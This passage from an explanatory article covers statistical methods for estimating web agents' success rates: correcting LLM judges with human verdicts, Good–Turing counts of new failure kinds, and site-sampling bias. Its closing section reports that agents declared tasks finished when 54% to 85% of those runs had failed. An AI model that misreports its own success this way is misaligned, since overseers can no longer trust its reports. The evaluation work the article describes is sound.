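The method was designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Two web agents can take different routes and both succeed, so a tester would have to compare final answers or saved results instead of clicks. Agents built on similar models may also make the same mistake, which keeps their agreement high while their success falls. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address the related problem that a model's own biases grow when the data change. They combine the model's outputs with those of a large general-purpose model, then compare the model's outputs with this combined reference.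 This method too seems to be untested on web agents.

Such estimates are probably most useful for deciding what to check first. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reached that conclusion from 316 prediction tasks on tables of data. A model's scores on unlabelled examples helped identify promising tasks but couldn't replace a check against correct answers.

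### Correcting many judge verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a cheap judge's verdicts on many runs with human verdicts on a few. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic formula, which in terms of success rates is:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled runs

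A verdict is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the second term measures how far the judge is off on average. *StructAgent* (2026) provides realistic numbers. Its judge passed 7 of 150 Mind2Web runs that people had failed, and failed 14 that people had passed. Suppose the same judge passes 60% of 1,000 similar runs that nobody has checked:

estimate = 0.60 + (14 − 7) / 150 = 0.647

The 95% margin of error is 6.7 points, compared with 7.6 points for the 150 human verdicts alone. Adding the judge's verdicts therefore reduces the margin about as much as 47 more human verdicts would. The gain is modest for 1,000 runs because the judge was wrong on 14% of the runs that people checked.

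The main strength of prediction-powered inference is that it doesn't need an accurate judge. On 292 web agent runs, of which 32% had succeeded, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that judges built on general language models recognised only 35% to 65% of the successes. Of the runs they passed, 77% to 89% had succeeded. A judge that recognised half the successes and was right about 80% of the runs it passed would report a success rate of 20% instead of 32%. A smaller specialised judge passed more runs, and its published error rates imply a reported success rate of about 43%. Prediction-powered inference would correct both estimates, though a less accurate judge gives a wider range. It also avoids the division that makes a correction based on sensitivity and specificity unstable when the judge is poor.

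In a test by Merad and colleagues, a judge overestimated the share of risky conversations with AI assistants by 13 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and 468 conversations that only the judge had labelled, the method gave an estimate as precise as one from 143 to 157 human labels alone. The method doesn't seem to have been tested on web agents' success rates.

The labelled runs have to be a random sample of the same kind of runs as the unlabelled ones. Merad and colleagues say that testers break this rule more often than any other, typically by reusing old labels. After a redesign, a tester would break it by correcting the judge with human verdicts from the old design. A judge's accuracy can change a lot between sites. *Hippo* (2026) used a judge to decide whether successes on WebArena were genuine or lucky. Among runs where people had reached a verdict, the judge agreed with them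 on all of those from the shopping and Reddit sites, but on only 84.6% of those from the map site.

To estimate how the agent will do on new sites in general, people should label runs from a random sample of sites and use site averages in the calculation. Otherwise, an estimate based on 150 labels from three sites will look far more precise than it is. As a rule of thumb, the usual formula for the range needs about 50 labelled sites. With fewer, Merad and colleagues recommend resampling instead. It is also safer to choose in advance which runs people will label because, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of the method assume that earlier results don't influence this choice.

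The method also treats human verdicts as correct. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of people agreed on only 88.4% of phone agents' runs before discussing their differences, so a single reviewer's mistakes could shift the estimate by several percentage points.

### How many failures will be of a new kind?

A developer may also want to know how many of an agent's future failures will be of a kind that nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers this with a simple count:

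share of future failures that are new in kind = kinds seen exactly once / all failures seen

Suppose a tester sorts 60 failures by cause, and 12 of the causes appear only once. About 12/60 = 20% of future failures will then have a new cause. This estimate comes from removing each failure in turn and comparing it with the other 59, since 12 of the 60 have a cause that none of the others share.

If the 60 failures came from 200 runs, the agent fails 30% of the time, and about 6% of all runs will fail in a new way (0.30 × 0.20). With only 60 failures, the 20% estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points or more.

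The estimate depends heavily on how finely the tester sorts the failures. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, sorted 3,037 failures into six broad kinds, such as stopping too early or repeating an action. At most six kinds could have appeared only once, so the estimate could not exceed 0.2%. Such a low figure would not show that an agent can handle an unfamiliar calendar. A sensible rule is to treat two failures as different kinds if they would need different fixes.

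The estimate also assumes that failures occur independently, but one unusual site can produce a dozen. To allow for this, the tester can count the number of sites on which each kind of failure appeared. If 20 kinds each appeared on only one of 15 sites, leaving out a site at random would remove 20/15 ≈ 1.3 kinds on average, so the next site should add about 1.3 new kinds. No published work appears to have checked such forecasts for web agents.

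### When the estimates go wrong

The ranges for new sites assume that the tested sites are a random sample, but benchmark designers usually choose well-known ones. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) notes that Online-Mind2Web, for example, uses popular sites. Popular sites may be easier for an agent because they were in its model's training data, or harder because their pages are more complex.

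A test on only famous sites can underestimate an agent's failure rate if users also visit less famous ones. Suppose that 60% of an agent's tasks are on famous sites, where it fails 5% of the time, and 40% are on less famous ones, where it fails 25% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 13%, but a test on only famous sites would show 5%. A tester can avoid this error by drawing sites at random from a list of those that users asked the agent to visit.

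No sample of today's sites is a random sample of future designs. The Qwen-3 4B model that Ishmam and Marino trained on their oldest design averaged 17% on the next three but scored 9.7% on the fifth. Averaging the results across designs hides a steady decline like that. All the methods in this section could also miss the effect of something new to the web, such as a type of control no earlier site used.

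Agents' own reports can greatly overstate how well they perform on a new layout. Yin and colleagues ran 519 tasks on seven self-hosted sites, with and without a change that made each task harder but still possible, and checked what the site had saved. The changes lowered the success rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points, compared with 10 points for people trying a task for the first time. Of the runs on changed sites that an agent declared finished, 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the agent. The researchers chose the changes to be difficult, so these failure rates are probably higher than on ordinary sites.

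One group of changes made a site report success without saving anything, and 70% of agent runs with such a change failed. An agent that sees a "Saved" message has good reason to be confident, so thresholded confidence would count the run as a success. Several agents would probably agree with each other, and a judge that sees only screenshots could make the same mistake. Human verdicts can correct the estimate only if the reviewer checks the result itself, for example by looking for the reservation in the hotel's list of bookings.
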